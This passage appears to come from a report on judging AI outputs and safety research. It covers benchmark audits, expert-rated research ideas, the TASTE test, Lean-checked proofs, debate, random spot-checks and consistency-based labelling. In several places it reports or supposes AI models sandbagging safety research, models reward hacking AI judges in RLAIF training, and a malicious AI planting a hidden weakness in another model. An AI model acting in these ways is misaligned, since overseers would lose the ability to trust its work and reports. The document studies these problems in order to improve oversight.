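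CMT-Benchmark, a test of 50 questions about the physics of materials, provides better evidence. The auditors examined every question, regardless of how the model had done, and found fault with 30, even though researchers in the field had written the test. They repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on almost the same set of questions then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. A repair could make a question easier, but Ansari and colleagues say they only corrected errors and stated assumptions that a solver needed.

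Some of the faults were ambiguities, which the person who wrote the question has special authority to resolve. One question in another test asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The question's author can settle which convention was meant, but can still get the energy wrong under either one.

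### Research ideas before and after the work

Experts also have to judge work that nobody has done yet, such as a research proposal competing for money or time. Their verdict is then a prediction, because there is no calculation to recheck. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested such predictions in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having people carry out the proposed ideas.

The ideas all concerned new ways of prompting language models. Human researchers had written some of them, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the rest. In an earlier study, experts had scored the written ideas before anyone had tried them, without knowing which were which. The team then randomly assigned each researcher an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Of the 43 people who completed a project, 19 had a human idea and 24 had an AI one. They spent an average of 103 hours each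 and wrote short papers about the results. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
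| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones before people tried them out and slightly lower afterwards. The final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. It does show that the AI ideas lost their initial lead, because their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures.

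Reviewers' comments suggest a reason for the drop. Before seeing results, many assumed the method would succeed. One praised a proposal "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterwards, reviewers could see whether the method had improved on simpler ones and how much computing it needed. Changes to the experiments explain little of the drop. In six of the AI projects, researchers had replaced a planned human evaluation with automatic scoring, which reviewers disliked, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

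The experts were also poor at telling better ideas from worse ones within each group. An idea's score on paper was mostly a weak predictor of its score after the work was done, and AI ideas that scored higher for excitement on paper tended to score somewhat lower for it afterwards. With so few ideas in each group, these correlations are imprecise.

The later scores are still human opinions, though better informed. The drop in novelty scores is a little suspicious, since a disappointing experiment doesn't make an idea less original. The full papers may have made similarities to earlier work easier to see, or poor results may have lowered reviewers' opinion of everything else. The effectiveness scores are closer to an outcome check because reviewers could base them on measured results. We can learn little from the study about the ideas of current models, which are far more capable than Claude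 3.5 Sonnet, but it is good evidence that experts can prefer one set of proposals for qualities that the experiments don't bear out.

### Choosing between safety proposals

Carrying out every proposal is too slow for routine use, so some tests rely on experts' opinions of the proposals instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built such a test for AI safety research. They write that for tasks this hard to verify, "we have to use human judgment as ground truth".

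Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each in response to a question that might motivate a project. Four safety researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The team estimated agreement by comparing the two pairs' preferences, so that two people would not count as agreeing merely because one had persuaded the other.

Agreement was 53% before the discussions and rose to 68% for revised preferences in which the researchers had strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limiting how often each proposal could appear, left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. The answer key therefore covers the cases on which experts agree most, and a second expert would still disagree with almost a quarter of its answers.

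Baig and colleagues reported that the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs, and the lowest-scoring model did so in about 41%. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is only weak evidence that a model can match the researchers' choices better than chance.

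One explanation is that models are bad at judging research, which fits Chandra and colleagues' impression that AI agents in physics focus too much on details a physicist would consider dull. But the researchers who supplied the labels may share a taste that has little to do with which projects succeed, and a model could fail to match that taste and still judge research well. The web-page experts in Dooskin's study agreed with one another far more than with the results, and the experts in Si and colleagues' study preferred ideas that then disappointed.

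Carrying out both options in a random sample of the pairs would separate these two explanations. If the researchers' favourites produced better results and the models' choices did not, the models would lack judgement that the researchers have. If neither group's choices predicted the results, the key would reflect only the researchers' taste. The models might also predict the results better than the researchers, in which case the key would have marked correct choices as wrong, as a panel of Go commentators might have done with AlphaGo's move 37.

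The way the test presents the proposals may also affect models' scores. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. On 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 matched the researchers 69% of the time. Testing models on the same pairs with and without the motivating question would show how much this lowers their agreement with the researchers.

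A model may also put less effort into safety research than into other work. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes an OpenAI test in which Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on otherwise matched tasks. Someone could check whether this affects TASTE by rewriting the proposals as ordinary machine-learning projects of equal merit and seeing whether the scores rise.

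Testing the model on more pairs would show whether its below-chance score was bad luck. If it still scored well below 50% on a much larger set, ignorance of what the researchers like would not explain the score, because anyone could predict their preferences by reversing its answers. The model would either value the opposite qualities or be choosing the wrong proposal on purpose.

For some safety research, measured results can replace expert preference. Anthropic had AI agents propose and test remedies for ten specific failures in AI models, then tried the best remedies on a test the agents had not used. Other substitutes are less convincing. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations and asks models to predict the order, which they do poorly. This avoids hiring experts, but a citation only shows that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning, so the ranking still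 depends on human reactions, though they come later and from many more people.

### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a program can do most of the checking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, which had been open since the late 1970s, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check.

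The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities with similar formulas that are computed from a square table of numbers. For a 2-by-2 table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of more than two billion billion products. A shortcut computes the determinant with only a few thousand multiplications. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

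Both companies also supplied versions in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. To skip a step, a writer has to enter "sorry", which marks the step as assumed, as mvidmar explains in the newsletter *The AI Architect*. Readers can therefore find out whether a proof is complete without understanding it, which saves experts a great deal of time. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, which ran to 249 pages and came with formal proofs that anyone can recheck by machine.

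When Lean has accepted a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, even if experts find the proof ugly or the result surprising. A panel of referees could only have given evidence that the steps were sound.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. If its definition of a computation accidentally left out subtraction and negative numbers, Lean would still accept a correct proof that no such computation can find the permanent efficiently. But that result is much weaker than VP ≠ VNP, and mathematicians have known it since the 1980s.

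Checking for such a slip requires comparing the definitions in the Lean file with those in the literature, which is much less work than reading the whole proof. Mathematicians' usage determines what "VP" and "VNP" mean, but experts can make mistakes when they compare a file with that usage. Having two proofs from different companies could help if each company wrote its own formal statement, because someone could then try to prove in Lean that the two statements are equivalent. A failure might expose an error in one of them, although a success would not rule out the same error in both.

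Lean also can't determine whether someone had already written the argument, as mvidmar points out, so people still have to search the literature to judge originality. It can't show that a theorem matters either, since it also accepts correct proofs of trivial identities. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Part of that verdict is a prediction that later work can test, for example by showing whether the new methods help with P ≠ NP. The rest depends on what complexity theorists most want to understand, and their own judgement may be the only standard for that.

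## Helping people judge answers beyond their own knowledge

With a proof checker like Lean, people only have to judge whether a formal statement is the right one. Most answers can't be checked this way, and the person asking often knows less than the model. Researchers have looked for ways to help people judge answers they couldn't have produced themselves. Most of these methods rely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

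*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses the standard example of Sudoku. Solving a hard puzzle can take an hour of trial and error. A person with no skill at Sudoku can check a filled-in grid in a few minutes by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9, and this check catches every mistake.

Suppose a model writes a 200-step plan for moving a hospital to a new building, and step 31 cancels a phone contract that step 140 depends on. Each step looks sensible on its own, so a reviewer has to compare steps to find the conflict, and 200 steps make 19,900 pairs. A careful planner might write a sound plan in less time than it takes to be sure that this one has no flaws.

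### Whether checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, based his research strategy largely on the idea that evaluating work is easier than doing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he proposed that AI systems do much of the research on making AI safe while people evaluate the results. He argued that comparing smartphones is far easier than building a better one, and that the same holds for most jobs and sports. He also cited a machine-learning conference where writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can agree on a bad paper.

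Leike himself gave exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and buyers of nutritional supplements can't find out what is in them without a laboratory. He also warned that evaluation may be much harder when someone is trying to deceive the evaluator. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it.

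John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that checking answers is not easy in general. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, to this question. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate almost anything.

Wentworth argues that the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one comes from a biased set of examples. People often support it with the conjecture that P ≠ NP, but NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture is no guide to problems outside it. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, for instance, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

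One reply is that a customer can reject any program that might not stop and ask for one that obviously will. Wentworth answers that an opponent could look for a program that looks sure to stop but isn't. A third party could then point out the trick. A reviewer who is told to compare steps 31 and 140 of the hospital plan can confirm the problem in a minute, and Leike says the same of software bugs in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. This approach therefore depends on people recognising a flaw once someone has shown it to them. Wentworth doubts that they reliably can, and cites the poor record of juries.

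### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to point out each other's flaws:

1. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and can attack what the other has said.
3. A human judge, who may know much less than either model, decides which one gave the most true and useful information.
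4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In a debate about the hospital plan, one model might say that the plan works and the other might cite steps 31 and 140 to argue that it doesn't. If the first replies that step 90 sets up a new phone line, the judge only has to read step 90. Proponents of debate hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best way to win.

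Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads a proposed solution can settle questions in NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. It includes questions about who can force a win in a game of limited length. A written proof that White can win might need a reply to every possible move by Black, and so could be far too long to read. In a debate, one model plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. The verdict is reliable only if both play perfectly.

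The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These debaters could pick misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, whereas a model arguing in words can make things up.

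### Debates with human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that in earlier tests with people, debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' answers to questions about long passages. In the paper's own experiment, judges could question the debaters between turns, and they did better than with *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for one answer whether or not it is right. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

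In both studies the debaters could read the passage and the judge couldn't, so the debates may have helped mainly by showing the judge the relevant quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. With an unfamiliar scientific claim, the judge can often see the evidence but not assess it.

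An experiment from October 2026 comes closer to that situation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Participants picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also pick the false statement about 1970s policy on them.

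| What participants saw | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| One adviser (consultancy) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The first row is good evidence that debate changed some mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it makes people reliable judges. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, and 92 people flipping coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. A debate that only made people unsure enough to guess would have raised accuracy from 41% to about 50%, roughly half of the observed gain.

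The second row doesn't establish that the benefit carries over to related questions, although Carro and colleagues write that it does. Because these participants answered different questions before and after, the researchers compared their final accuracy with chance and found no significant difference. They also point out that the two debate groups finished with almost the same accuracy, but the margin of error on that comparison is about 14 percentage points, too wide to show that the debates worked equally well in both groups.

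Participants' confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. After reading a debate on their question, 61.3% of participants answered correctly, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When the researchers combined individual verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, the votes were 45.8% accurate before the debate and 65.3% accurate after it. Letting groups discuss the debate before answering did not help.

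A debater can also win for reasons unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use padding, jargon, logical fallacies or *anchoring*, which exploits people's tendency to stick with the first information they receive. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Overall, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. The study was too small to show that any one trick worked by itself.

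The team kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary jargon or padding might have less effect. But training a model to win debates would select tricks in a similar way, because it reinforces whatever sways the judge. The effects might cancel out if both debaters learned the same tricks, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Debate as a source of rewards

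When a judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps AI judges accept fewer wrong answers on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. One model proposed an answer and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

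Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to confirm that this explains the difference.

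Adding rebuttals to a single criticism made no measurable difference to how well the judge did. This fits poorly with the original theory, in which successive replies narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. It also suggests that much of the practical benefit comes from having someone look for errors.

Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on these verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on verdicts of this kind, using competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is like RLHF, but an AI model replaces the human raters.) A weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times. If it accepted the solution six of those times, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

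When they trained the solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, much as Wen and colleagues' models had learned to mislead people. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed high for much longer. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its criticisms became much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limiting criticisms to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues concede that a short limit can also stop a critic from explaining a complicated error clearly.

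### Repeating a small check

Without a critic to point out flaws, a person can still make many small checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) works out how much such checks can prove. A false claim can get through in two ways. Even when the person carries out a check correctly, it may miss the error, with probability at most q. The person may also carry out the check wrongly, though they do it correctly with probability at least c.

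A false claim is certain to fail only if the person does the check correctly and the check catches the error. The probability of both is at least c(1 − q), so a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

Suppose a model reports the product of two large tables of numbers, which would be slow to multiply by hand. The reviewer can instead choose columns of the reported product at random, add them up, and compare the result with the correct total, worked out from the original tables. If any number in the product is wrong, this check exposes the error at least half the time, so q is 0.5. If the reviewer does the check correctly 90% of the time, a wrong product passes one check with probability at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. It passes five checks, each with a new random choice of columns, with probability at most 0.55⁵, or about 5%.

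Now suppose that one reviewer in ten has misunderstood the method and passes everything, while the other nine never make a mistake. Reviewers still do 90% of the checks correctly, but a wrong product now passes n checks with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ, which never falls below 10%.

| Number of checks | Independent 10% chance of a mistake on each check | One reviewer in ten always makes the same mistake |
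|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 5% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 10% |

Repetition therefore stops helping for the same reason that adding raters can't remove a shared error. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee excludes the second case because it requires c to hold before every check, whatever happened earlier, including unnoticed mistakes. A reviewer who has misunderstood the method fails that condition, but you couldn't tell from an average success rate of 90%. Including a product with a known error would expose such a reviewer.

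More checks also create more chances to reject a true claim. If the reviewer gets each check right 90% of the time and any mistake could lead to rejection, a correct product might pass five checks only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Random checks are also inefficient when a flaw affects only one place. In a conference schedule with 100 requirements and one double-booked speaker, a randomly chosen requirement reveals the conflict only 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, again with c at 90%, the reviewer would need more than 300 successful checks to reduce the risk of accepting the schedule to 5%, while going through the whole list once would take 100. The hospital plan is even harder to check because nobody has a complete list of what it requires. They did not measure how reliably people carry out such checks, so the 90% is an assumption.

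### Splitting a hard question into parts

People could also divide a hard question into smaller ones, judge each part and combine the results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) argues that this may not work for questions without clear criteria. Its main example is whether a new AI system is pursuing a hidden objective. One part of that question might be how relevant an experiment on a different model is to the new system. Experts can still disagree about this, as the safety researchers behind TASTE often did about research proposals, but existing methods assume that one person can judge each part correctly.

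Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a question can still help when the parts are hard, as long as they are easier to judge than the whole. But slightly easier may not be enough. Suppose a judge gets the whole question right 70% of the time and each of ten parts right 95% of the time. If the final answer depends on all ten parts and the errors are independent, the judge gets every part right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For splitting to be worthwhile, the judge would have to get each part right more than about 96.5% of the time.

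Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Combining the parts is difficult even if people have judged each one well. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same assumption, which has a one-in-five chance of being false, the chance is one in five. Someone who reads each paper separately could estimate its reliability correctly and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method handles this satisfactorily, because nobody knows all the assumptions the papers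 share.

### Labels from a model's own consistency

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train a model without outside labels. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from the others and none contradict each other. For example, two solutions to the same sum can't both be marked correct if they reach different answers. The model then trains on these labels. On tests that included mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers and better than training on crowd labels.

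The method can succeed because a model may have learned the right answer from its training text, and true statements are consistent with one another. But false statements can be consistent too. The method can't label both "Canberra is Australia's only capital" and "Sydney is Australia's only capital" as true without contradiction, but it can label either one true and the other false. Labels on related statements, such as those about where Australia's parliament meets, might make Canberra the more consistent choice, but might not if the model has learned a set of mistakes that fit together. The most predictable labels could also reflect what most people believe instead of what is true.

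The method also failed when the researchers chose an arbitrary standard, that poems about the sun are better than other poems. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model distinguished that preference from others. Consistency among a model's answers cannot reveal what a particular reader likes, so someone has to ask the reader.

An answer that stays the same under questioning isn't necessarily true either. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer questions and defend its answers while Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged them. On a set of graduate-level science questions, answers that Sonnet never changed and Haiku accepted were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. But on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet kept and Haiku accepted 32% of the initial answers that were wrong according to the answer key, and only 25% of those that were right. Errors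 in the key make these figures less certain, but there is no sign in them that a stable answer was more likely to be correct.

Agreement between models has similar limits. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two models that disagreed look for the exact point of dispute and change their answers. AI judges then chose correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The method assumes that the models are trying to find the truth, and even honest models can both settle on the wrong answer.

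Such mistaken agreement may be more likely when the models are copies of each other. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges correct or incorrect beliefs and had them discuss a debate in panels of seven. When the judges were all copies of one model, those in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while those in an incorrect minority switched to the right one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds, judges in a correct minority switched 11.1% of the time and those in an incorrect minority 27.8%, so discussion was more likely to correct a mistake than to spread one.
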